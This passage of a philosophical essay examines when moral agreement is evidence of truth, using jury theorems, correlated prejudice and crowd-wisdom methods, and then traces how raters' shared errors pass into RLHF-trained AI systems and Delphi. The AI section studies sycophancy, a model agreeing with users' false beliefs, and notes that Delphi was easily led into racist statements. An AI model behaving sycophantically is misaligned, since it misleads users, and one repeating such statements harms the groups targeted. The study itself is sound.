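Another set of simulations addresses correction more directly. Critics complain that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, so that a person who starts with prejudices will end with them. Freivogel's research poster *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests this by comparing the formal model with two deliberately simple ways of tidying up beliefs. In the first, which Freivogel calls streamlining, an agent finds the smallest set of principles that covers her starting commitments and then accepts whatever those principles imply. In the second, she keeps her commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random.

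Freivogel ran 11,250 simulations with two settings of the weights. With one setting, agents who followed the formal model moved further from their starting commitments than agents who streamlined, and ended up with simpler theories. They also kept fewer inconsistencies than agents who gave up one commitment at random. With the other setting, agents who followed the model did worse than these lazier methods on distance and inconsistency, and about the same on simplicity. The successful settings generally gave a lot of weight to Account and Systematicity. He concludes that the method need not be too conservative if people take these two criteria seriously.

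This is a reasonable answer to critics who say that seeking coherence never changes anyone's views much. It is a weaker answer to those who worry about prejudice, because a consistent, simple belief can still be false. Distance from the starting view is also an awkward measure of success, since people should move away from their prejudices but keep their true beliefs.

Suppose a valley man believes that hill people can govern themselves, but everything else he believes supports the council. If he cares mostly about fit and simplicity, he will drop that belief, just as Leila dropped Switch.

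### Adding truth to a model

None of these simulations contains a moral truth for the agents to find. Baumgaertner and Lassiter set aside the debate about moral realism, and Freivogel's artificial sentences are not about anything. So the simulations can measure how well beliefs fit together and how much agents agree, but they can't show that agents who converge have corrected a mistake.

Leila's case illustrates this. If Principle is true, two of her three starting judgments were true, and all four of her commitments are true after reflection. If Judge, Switch and Bridge are true and Principle is false, all three of her starting judgments were true, but only two of her four commitments are true after reflection. Her score rises to 0.994 in both cases. A thousand people who started where she did would all reach the same conclusion, whether or not it was true.

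Beisbart and colleagues represent background theories, the main addition in wide reflective equilibrium, only through the fixed set of arguments. If the valley scholars' theory about natural rulers is one of these background theories, agents have to treat it as settled. They can revise their judgments in light of the theory but can't revise the theory itself, which may be where the shared mistake lies.

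A researcher could fairly easily add a standard of truth to Beisbart and colleagues' model. For each topic, she could pick one complete and consistent set of answers and label it true without showing it to the agents. (A constructivist could treat this set as what people would accept under fair conditions.) She could then give the agents starting commitments that contain errors, with different errors for each agent in some runs and the same error for all of them in others. Counting the true commitments before and after reflection would show whether agents who converge also become more accurate, and whether they still do so when they share an error.

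She would also need runs in which agents can revise their background theories and talk to agents outside their community. In other runs, agents would need to receive evidence that depends on the true answers, as the surveyor's report did in the valley, and not on their existing beliefs.

The hardest decision would be how to choose the true answers. If she always chose answers that follow from one simple principle, agents who prefer simple theories would tend to find them, but only because she had set up the test in their favour. She would also have to try answers that don't follow from any simple principle, and the results would probably differ. Moral philosophers disagree about which kind is more like morality. Utilitarians think a single principle covers everything, while many of their opponents think there are several basic duties with no simple rule for ranking them.

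## When agreement is evidence of truth

In a simulation, a researcher sets the true answers and can count how often agents who agree are right. People who agree on a moral question have no such answers to check against, so they need another way to judge how strongly their agreement suggests they are right. Condorcet, who thought the emancipation of slaves should take decades, published a mathematical answer in 1785.

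### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Condorcet's jury theorem has two assumptions:

- Competence: every judge has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
- Independence: whether one judge is right makes no difference to the probability that another is.

If both hold, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. When each of n judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

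P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With three judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 judges the figure is about 98 per cent. The judges are like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. In a long series the share of heads will be close to 60 per cent, and it will hardly ever fall below half.

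If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. A larger group is less likely to be right than a smaller one, because majority voting magnifies the judges' tendency to be wrong.

Moral questions often have more than two possible answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Christian List and Robert Goodin proved a jury theorem for such cases in 2001. If each judge has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the right punishment for a crime and a 30 per cent chance of choosing each of two wrong ones, the most popular choice in a very large group will almost certainly be right, even though most judges may be wrong.

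### What the theorem presupposes about ethics

The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes this as the theorem's main metaphysical assumption. The right answer also can't depend on how the group votes. Moral realists can accept this easily.

Some constructivists can accept it too. How real citizens vote doesn't affect what the parties in Rawls's original position would choose, so a vote among citizens could be evidence of what they would choose. But the theorem is no use to someone who thinks a village's actual consensus makes its caste rule just, because in her view the majority can't be wrong.

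The judges must also be answering the same question. A valley man might support the council because he thinks its rule over the hills is just, or because it keeps his taxes low. If he votes for it for the second reason, his vote is not evidence that its rule is just.

The competence assumption, that each judge is right more often than a coin toss would be, is harder to defend in ethics than it looks. People may fall below that standard on a particular kind of question, even if they probably meet it over all the judgments they make in a lifetime. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), the economist Franz Dietrich and the political theorist Kai Spiekermann argue in partial defence of the assumption that someone who was usually wrong about yes-or-no questions could notice her failures and reverse her opinions, which would make her usually right.

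This works for a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained. A slaveholder could be wrong about slavery all his life without experiencing anything he would count as a failure. Brandt's complaint that nobody had given a reason to trust people's initial moral convictions also applies here. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend a moral consensus has already assumed that the people in it tend to be right about questions of that kind.

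### One prejudice and 101 judges

Suppose the judges are right 60 per cent of the time on average, but not independently. In a fifth of cases a prejudice they all share comes into play, and each of them is right only 30 per cent of the time. In the other cases each is right 67.5 per cent of the time. Their average competence is

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.675 = 0.60,

the same as before. Anyone who tested the judges one at a time would find no difference between this group and the independent one. The difference appears only when they vote.

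| Number of judges | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

With eleven judges, the prejudice makes little difference. With 101, the majority is almost always right when the prejudice is absent and almost always wrong when it is present. Adding more judges can't raise the majority's overall accuracy above 80 per cent, because they have the same prejudice in the same cases. Rawls hoped that individual leanings would cancel out, but that can happen only with errors that vary from judge to judge, and a group of 101 has already removed most of those.

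A mistaken majority can be as large as a correct one. In this example, about 67.5 per cent of the judges support the right answer when there is no prejudice, and about 70 per cent support the wrong answer when there is. If 69 of the 101 judges agree, the chance that they are right is about 81 per cent, barely above the 80 per cent we would have given before seeing the count. If 80 agree, the chance falls to about 54 per cent, because prejudice produces slightly larger majorities.

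The prejudices that matter most in the history of moral error were strong, which makes a large majority less reassuring than it would be if shared prejudices were usually weak. Nearly everyone in a slave society might accept slavery, for example. If a prejudice lowered each judge's chance of being right only to 45 per cent, the wrong answer would win with about 55 per cent of the vote, and a 70 per cent majority would be good evidence.

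### Why independence and competence conflict

Dietrich and Spiekermann explain these results by looking at what causes people's opinions. Two judges' votes can have the same cause even if the judges vote in secret and don't talk to each other, so these precautions don't guarantee that the votes are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. If we learn that one juror thinks the defendant is innocent, we have more reason to think the day is sunny, and so more reason to expect the next juror to think he is innocent too, even if the two have never met.

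Evidence can also be a common cause. If every witness in a trial lies convincingly, each juror may reason well and still reach the wrong verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds shared language, concepts and methods. In ethics, we would have to add upbringing, religion and the interests of the class most judges belong to.

We can restore independence by considering only cases in which the common causes are the same. Suppose we already know that all ten doctors learned from the textbook that understates women's pain. If the textbook is the only common influence on their opinions, finding that one doctor has ranked a woman too low tells us nothing new about the other nine. But in these cases the doctors are usually wrong, so the competence assumption fails.

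If we instead consider all the patients the doctors rank, men and women together, they may well be right more often than not. The competence assumption then holds, but their errors are no longer independent, because if one doctor is mistaken, the patient is more likely to be a woman and the other doctors are more likely to be mistaken too. Condorcet's theorem requires both assumptions to hold for the same set of cases, and they almost never do.

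Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore drop the assumption that judges are competent in every case and distinguish between easy and hard problems. On an easy problem each judge is right with probability p, which is above one half, and on a hard problem with probability 1 − p. They prove that as the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. The 80 per cent ceiling in the table is a limit of the same kind, since four-fifths of the cases were free of the prejudice.

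They also warn that larger groups may do worse if judges' accuracy is not exactly as far above 50 per cent on easy problems as it is below 50 per cent on hard ones. Suppose judges are right 95 per cent of the time on 60 per cent of problems and 45 per cent of the time on the rest. A single judge is right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 75 per cent of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 60 per cent of the time. On the hard problems, individual judges do almost as well as a coin toss, but their slight shared bias makes the majority of a very large group wrong nearly every time.

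On Condorcet's assumptions, a community that wants to be right more often only needs more voters. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that more realistic assumptions make deliberation and education important again. In the example with 101 judges, a school that cut the chance of the prejudice from 20 to 10 per cent would raise the ceiling from 80 to 90 per cent, which no number of extra judges could do.

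### Finding judges who make different mistakes

The other way to raise the ceiling is to add judges who don't have the same prejudice. Suppose three traditions each have their own prejudice, which comes into play in a fifth of cases independently of the other two. Each tradition has so many judges that its majority is right 80 per cent of the time. The probability that at least two of the three majorities are right is

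0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

A few hundred judges from three such traditions would therefore do better than a million from one.

Few real traditions are so separate. Their followers have traded with, conquered and converted each other for centuries, so a moral belief found in a dozen countries may have come from one empire. Even traditions that never had contact could share a prejudice if it comes from something common to all societies. People everywhere tend to favour their own group, and rulers nearly everywhere find reasons to justify staying in power. Many ancient societies practised slavery, but their agreement is poor evidence that it was right, because slaveholders in all of them had the same reason to approve of it.

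This suggests looking for judges with different interests as well. PBS's *When Does the Wisdom of the Crowds Turn Into the Madness of the Mob?* describes research finding that a group improves when it adds someone whose views are unrelated to its members' views, and improves more when it adds someone whose views tend to be the opposite. A landlord may overstate a fair rent and a tenant may understate it. If the two agree on a figure and neither can threaten the other, their agreement is better evidence than agreement among ten landlords, because their biases would have pushed their figures in opposite directions.

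Opposed interests don't guarantee independent judgments, though. The carriers in the caste village lost a great deal under the caste rule, but they shared their neighbours' religion and accepted the rule.

People can also reach the same conclusion by different methods. A utilitarian might oppose the council's rule because hill people would be happier without it, while someone else opposes it because adults have a right to a say in their own laws. Their agreement is useful confirmation if each would have accepted the opposite conclusion had the argument led there, but often they wouldn't have. If the utilitarian was already sure that the council was wrong and adjusted his estimates of happiness to fit, he has only repeated his original judgment. Daniels's independence constraint addresses the same problem within one person's beliefs.

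When two people agree, it helps to ask whether they would still have agreed if they had been wrong. Two valley scholars with the same teacher probably would have, but a valley scholar and a hill farmer who had never heard of each other's arguments probably wouldn't have, unless they both relied on something else they had in common. Nobody can list every common cause of a moral belief, so this test gives at best a rough idea of how many independent opinions are behind a consensus, though there will usually be far fewer than the number of people who agree.

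### What happens when people discuss a moral question

The judges considered so far vote without talking, but Habermas and Anderson both want them to hear each other. Discussion makes the judges' opinions less independent, because each person's evidence and arguments influence everyone, but it should also make the judges better informed. In experiments, the results of discussion vary a good deal.

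Psychologists have often found that when most members of a group lean one way, they tend to lean further that way after discussion, an effect called group polarisation. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) note in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* that researchers have observed this in attitudes to gender equality, race, punishment and religion. In a 1970 experiment, David Myers and George Bishop had high school students discuss racial questions with others whose level of prejudice was similar to theirs. The groups moved further apart, and the more prejudiced students became more prejudiced.

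In a later study, reported in 2000, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman found a comparable effect on punishment among more than 3,000 people who served on over 500 mock juries. The juries generally awarded higher damages than their median member had favoured before the discussion.

Neither result shows that the groups moved away from the truth. A group that starts out leaning the right way may move closer to it. But nearly everyone at a valley meeting about the hills would start on the council's side, and they would probably go home more certain than when they arrived.

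Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, are partly meant to avoid this. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together in small groups with trained moderators. Participants question experts from different sides and then answer the survey again. They hear from people they would not normally meet, so a one-sided discussion is less likely.

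A deliberative poll should help when the public is divided and poorly informed. But when a prejudice is almost universal, a random sample will share it, and so may the organisers who decide which materials are balanced. A poll in Britain in 1750 might have invited one merchant to defend the slave trade and another to propose reforming it. Comparing surveys taken before and after the deliberation would show how far the participants had changed their minds, but not whether their views had become more accurate.

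Navajas and colleagues studied discussion between people who disagreed. They ran experiments with the audiences of two events and analysed data from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. Participants heard short descriptions of controversial actions. In one, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby so that the soldiers won't find and kill the whole family. Another concerned an abortion after twenty weeks of pregnancy. Participants rated each action from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and rated their confidence on a similar scale.

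They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes to discuss each case. If they agreed on a rating, they wrote it down; otherwise, they wrote an X. In Buenos Aires, they also gave a second private rating afterwards.

Depending on the case, between 34 and 56 per cent of participants had started at 0 or 10. Groups whose members were further apart agreed less often. Among groups with a similar spread of opinion, agreement was more likely if the middle person was about halfway between the other two than if two members were close together and the third was far from both. Agreement was also more likely when the middle person was confident, especially if the people at the extremes were not. The middle person had more influence on the group's rating than either of the others. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays" and suggest that they mediate.

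In Buenos Aires, the group's average opinion became more extreme after 41.1 per cent of the debates, more moderate after 42.5 per cent, and neither after the remaining 16.4 per cent. The moves towards moderation were larger on average. Groups that agreed were more likely to become moderate, but less so if their starting opinions were lopsided. For example, three people who start at 0, 9 and 10 have an average of 6.3, so a consensus close to the middle person's 9 is more extreme than their starting average.

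The experiment gives good evidence about how strangers settle a disagreement in two minutes, but there was no correct rating to compare their answers with. A moderate answer is not more likely to be right just because people can agree on it. In a group of a slave trader, an abolitionist and Condorcet, Condorcet would have been the confident person in the middle, and the group might have agreed that the slaves should be freed only after a few decades.

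Researchers can measure accuracy when they ask about facts, but these results are mixed too. In 2018, several of the same researchers reported that combining the conclusions of a few debates gave better answers than combining the opinions of a large crowd. But Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found that crowds do worse when their members communicate, presumably because their errors are then correlated.

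The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how discussion could either improve or worsen people's judgment. Discussion usually makes individuals more competent, because when people share what they know, each of them can judge from more information. Diverse groups benefit most, since people who already know the same things have little to tell each other. But people also share misleading evidence, and they may follow a confident speaker who is wrong.

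The example with the shared prejudice shows how these effects can oppose each other. Suppose discussion raises each judge's accuracy on cases without the prejudice from 67.5 to 80 per cent, but also spreads the prejudice from a fifth of cases to a quarter. The average judge's overall accuracy then rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30), while the accuracy of a large majority falls from 80 to 75 per cent.

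If the discussion instead weakened the prejudice, so that it affected only a tenth of cases, the majority in a large group would be right 90 per cent of the time even if the judges were no better at anything else. For large groups, it matters much more whether discussion challenges their common mistake than whether it improves their general judgment. A discussion with the surveyor who visited the hill villages could challenge that mistake, but one among ten valley elders probably couldn't.

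### The surprisingly popular answer

Sometimes a few people in a group know the truth and the majority outvotes them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to find the right answer without knowing who these people are. They ask everyone what the answer is and what share of the group will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

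Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Most of those who say no know about Harrisburg and realise that many others don't. The group therefore predicts more yes votes than there are, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

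People's votes and confidence levels aren't always enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions that produce identical votes and confidence levels but have different correct answers. They assume that everyone reasons perfectly about probabilities, knows how the group would tend to vote if each answer were true, and is uncertain only about which answer is true.

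For Philadelphia, they suppose that 20 in 21 people would say yes if it were the capital, and that 2 in 3 say yes although it isn't. Before considering their own private evidence, everyone thinks that there is a 7 in 12 chance that it is the capital. By Bayes' rule, a person whose evidence favours yes becomes 2/3 confident in yes, and a person whose evidence favours no becomes 5/6 confident in no. Someone who is 2/3 confident in yes predicts that the share of yes votes will be

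2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7.

The same calculation gives 5/7 for someone who says no. Since two-thirds of the group say yes, the average prediction is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7, or about 81 per cent. The actual share is 67 per cent, so the method selects no.

The other question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The example assumes that people start out thinking there is a 1 in 3 chance that Columbia is the capital, and that 2 in 3 people say yes, but only 1 in 6 would if it weren't.

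| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the votes and confidence levels couldn't tell the two questions apart. The predictions distinguish them because they contain information about how common each answer would be if it were false.

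Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting overall. The improvement was largest for state capitals, at 48 per cent. It was only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split, which left less room for an answer to be more popular than predicted.

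The results for art are the most relevant to shared error. People know that most paintings are cheap, so when they can't place a painting they guess a low price. This is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same background belief once for every voter. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of putting it above $30,000, while the majority of a panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from half to about a quarter.

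### Could it reveal a moral mistake?

Suppose researchers ask valley people whether the council's rule over the hills is just, and 90 per cent say yes. Those who say yes expect 98 per cent to agree. The dissenters know how unpopular their view is and expect 90 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 90 = 97.2 per cent, above the actual 90, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the rule is unjust.

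Prelec and colleagues' method seems well suited to a community with a shared prejudice because it can select the tenth doctor's answer even when the other nine disagree. Rawls's 1951 test would discard her verdict because of that disagreement. Prelec and colleagues also intend the method for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as disputes about law, history or artistic merit, so moral questions are not obviously outside its scope.

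But a very different town could produce the same figures. Suppose open racism has become shameful there, and 10 per cent of residents privately support segregation while their neighbours think hardly anyone does. Segregation would then be surprisingly popular. In both towns the majority underestimates a quiet minority, and one of those minorities is wrong, so a surprisingly popular answer may show only that people are afraid to say what they think.

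The proof that the method works assumes that people's votes depend on the truth. More people would say that Philadelphia was the capital if it were, because they would have seen it on maps and in schoolbooks. To apply the reasoning to the valley, we have to assume that more people would approve of the council's rule if it were just than if it were unjust. If their approval comes entirely from how their parents raised them, 90 per cent might approve in either case. Perfect reasoners who knew this would predict 90 per cent, and there would be no surprise. Any surprise among real people would come from their ignorance of one another's opinions and would not be evidence of whether the rule is just.

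The method is more promising when the dissenters have learned something that most people haven't. The woman who spent a winter in a hill village knows how the villagers run their affairs, and she also knows that few of her neighbours have been there. The sailors who told Clarkson about the slave ships were in much the same position. But people with special knowledge can also have a stake in the outcome, as the West Indian planters did.

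Prelec and colleagues say the method can't overcome evidence that is missing or misleading for everyone. If nobody in the valley has visited the hills, or if everyone in the caste village accepts the caste rule and expects everyone else to, there is no informed minority for the method to find.

It would make sense to test the surprisingly popular method first on the factual beliefs behind a moral view. Researchers could ask a hospital's staff whether women on a ward are in more pain than their charts show, and how they expect their colleagues to answer. They could then compare the surprisingly popular answer, the one more staff gave than their colleagues predicted, with the women's own pain scores. If it matched those scores better than a majority vote did, doctors could use the method to notice a common mistake about pain before most of them recognized it.

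## How errors shared by human judges pass into AI systems

Suppose the hospital with the faulty textbook wants an AI assistant that advises on pain relief, and asks its ten doctors to help train it. A developer shows them pairs of answers to the same question and asks which is better. If nine of the doctors keep preferring answers that offer women a weaker drug, the assistant will probably learn to offer women that drug, even though nobody tells it that women feel less pain.

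Roughly speaking, developers train many chatbots by taking a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous number of examples, and adjusting it to give answers that people prefer. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### How a reward model learns

The developer first trains a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer a score and uses the scores to predict which answer people will prefer. The usual formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is

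P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer the worse of two answers. The best fit makes the predicted probability 0.7, so if d is the worse answer's score minus the better answer's score,

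0.7 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

When raters prefer the worse answer, it gets the higher score. Fitting the formula cannot correct this, because raters' preferences are the only information it contains about an answer's quality.

Hiring more raters gives the developer a more precise estimate of their preference but does not correct an error they share. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer the worse answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000 raters and the same split, it runs from about 0.80 to 0.89. Similarly, a larger jury with a shared prejudice is more likely to return the wrong verdict.

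A reward model also uses the features of answers that raters preferred to score answers that nobody has rated. The prejudice of the doctors could therefore affect advice about patients and drugs that the doctors never considered.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how this step can enlarge a bias. An idealised version of the training multiplies the original probability of each answer y by exp(β × r(y)), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r(y) is the answer's score, and β is how strongly the training favours high scores.

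Suppose the language model originally gave the two answers equally often. With the gap of 0.85, it gives the worse answer 70 per cent of the time when β is 1, 93 per cent when β is 3, and 99 per cent when β is 5. At a β of 5, hardly any users would see the better answer, even though three raters in ten preferred it. The result also depends on how often the original model gave the worse answer. If it did so only 1 per cent of the time, a β of 3 would raise that to about 11 per cent.

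Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Under weak training pressure, sycophancy grows if answers that agree with a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. They found in computational experiments that such gaps were common. Human raters are a plausible source of these gaps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

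### What agreement between raters measures

Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how much the raters agree. This is a good way to catch people who click at random or misunderstand the instructions. But agreement only measures consistency, so it doesn't reveal errors the raters share, such as the nine doctors' shared error about women.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula that shows how much pooling can help. The average squared error of a pooled rating is

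b² + cV + (1 − c)V/k,

where b is the raters' average bias, V is the variance of each rater's remaining error, c is the correlation between different raters' remaining errors, and k is the number of raters. Suppose doctors guess women's pain scores on a scale from 0 to 10 and guess 2 points too low on average, with V = 4 and c = 0.25. One doctor's average squared error is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8. With ten doctors it falls to 5.3, and with a thousand it is barely above 5. Comparing the doctors with each other reveals only the last part of the error, the 3 that extra doctors can remove. A developer could eliminate nearly all the visible disagreement and still have most of the error.

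Some methods also use agreement to decide which raters to trust. The best known comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Treat the majority answer in each case as provisionally true.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the provisional truth is yes and when it is no.
3. Work out the probable truth again, giving more weight to raters whose answers seem to depend on it.
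4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

This can work well when raters make unrelated mistakes, which, as *CARE* (2026) notes, methods of this kind typically assume.

Suppose the ten doctors judge whether each of fifty men and fifty women needs a strong painkiller, and all hundred need one. Nine doctors say yes for the men and no for the women. The tenth says yes for everyone. The method starts by treating the majority answers as correct, so the nine doctors seem perfect. The tenth seems to say yes whatever the truth is, so her answers seem uninformative and the method gives them no weight. The estimates settle immediately, and the only doctor who was right every time has no influence.

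Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, but the models share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best judges from seven model families, taken together, were worth only about 1.9 independent judges. Choosing models from different families barely helped, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two families. The Dawid–Skene method, which weights judges' votes by their estimated reliability, did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on one dataset, getting 70.7 per cent of answers right against 72.0 per cent. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within a percentage point.

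*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests that models may make the same mistakes because they share training data or conventions for evaluating answers, among other possible causes. When several such models choose which examples to keep for training another model, their shared mistakes can affect what that model learns.

Testing the finished assistant against the doctors' answers wouldn't expose the error either. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that a language model agrees with humans when it repeats their errors, which limits every test that uses human labels as its standard. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, at least allows for the possibility that judges agree because they share a bias. To find out whether the doctors share one, the hospital would need evidence from outside the group, such as the women's own pain scores.

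### Separating values from mistakes

A developer might hope to learn what the doctors are trying to achieve instead of copying their choices. If the doctors want to relieve pain and are merely wrong about how much pain women feel, an AI assistant could pursue their aim without repeating their mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from her errors. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and false beliefs. Even if we knew what she would do in every situation, we could pair any reward function with some planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

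Three different explanations fit everything done by a doctor who gives women too little pain relief. He might value everyone's comfort equally but underestimate women's pain. He might estimate their pain correctly but care about it less. Or he might want all his patients to suffer but be so bad at causing suffering that he relieves most of their pain.

The third explanation is absurd, but a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner. By this measure, it is about as simple as the sensible explanation it reverses, because it adds only two minus signs, one for the doctor's values and one for his planning. An even simpler explanation is that he is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what he does, which requires little more than a description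 of his behaviour. A realistic account would also have to specify how strong each of his biases is and when it affects him.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are more complex than absurd ones. They point out that cultures differ about what counts as rational, and that people sometimes change their minds about it. Their claim seems likely to be right, but even if it is wrong, simplicity can't distinguish a realistic account from its reversal.

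Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. These opposite aims lead her to make the same move. In real life, we could try to tell them apart by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this relies on many assumptions about how people pursue their aims.

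Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about what people probably value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation can't supply. The formula for reward models includes one such assumption, that a rater usually chooses the answer she values more and occasionally slips at random. The two researchers note that a program built on this assumption will draw wrong conclusions from repeated errors, and the doctors' error is repeated. Better assumptions for the hospital would be that doctors want to relieve pain and that patients usually know how much pain they are in. A developer who built these in could classify the doctors' choices as mistakes.

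Someone has to choose the assumptions, though. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people share some normative assumptions. An AI system that used these could probably recognise that a gambler who keeps chasing his losses doesn't value losing money. But people in the valley don't regard their belief about hill people as a bias, so a system that used their assumptions would record that they value the council's rule over the hills.

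### Delphi and its crowdworkers

Delphi is probably the most direct attempt to teach a machine morality from ordinary people's judgments. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released it in 2021. Users could type in an action and get a short verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of the system and its failures.

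*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, an AI system trained on 1.7 million moral judgments from four existing datasets. Most of the judgments came from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks, and the paper reports using these crowdworkers' judgments "as is". On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 to 79.5 per cent for general-purpose models of the period, up to GPT-4, without examples to learn from. Delphi could also take account of context, calling it wrong to kill a bear, okay to kill one to save a child, and wrong to kill one to please a child.

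The 92.8 per cent is a measure of agreement. If the crowdworkers shared a prejudice, Delphi would have scored higher by learning it.

The public found problems within days of Delphi's release in 2021. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the website added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept. An early critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected that the data mixed moral judgments with medical advice and religious rules. For example, Delphi said that drinking soy milk was bad for someone allergic to soy, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee. Jiang and colleagues defend the data's breadth by citing moral psychologists who deny that there is a clear line between moral and conventional rules.

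To look for bias in Delphi, its developers needed a standard other than the crowdworkers' judgments. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all these rights and counted any denial as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and on about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. It made no errors on statements about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation.

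When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of Delphi's apparent errors may therefore have been descriptions of how the world treats poor people. Jiang and colleagues also found cultural mistakes. For example, Delphi classed eating with the left hand as normal in India, where people regard it as unclean.

The Delphi paper presents its AI system as an implementation of Rawls's 1951 procedure, which it describes as collecting many people's judgments about many cases and looking for patterns. This description leaves out Rawls's conditions for who counts as a competent judge and which judgments count as considered. Delphi's crowdworkers judged short descriptions, many of them of imaginary situations, without hearing from anyone involved. The patterns Delphi learned are spread across about 11 billion parameters,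 which nobody can read as a moral theory, rather than stated as a few simple principles.

Jiang and colleagues accept that a model trained on crowdworkers' judgments can pick up the prejudices those workers share. They say Rawls introduced reflective equilibrium to deal with such prejudices. Their model, Delphi, doesn't complete this process, they say, but they tried two steps towards it.

In the first, they selected about 78,000 questions that users had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender or other identities. They asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers and trained an improved version on the results. The error rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. This shows that crowdworkers would reject some of Delphi's errors when asked about them directly. Training on their corrections couldn't do much about errors that the crowdworkers still held.

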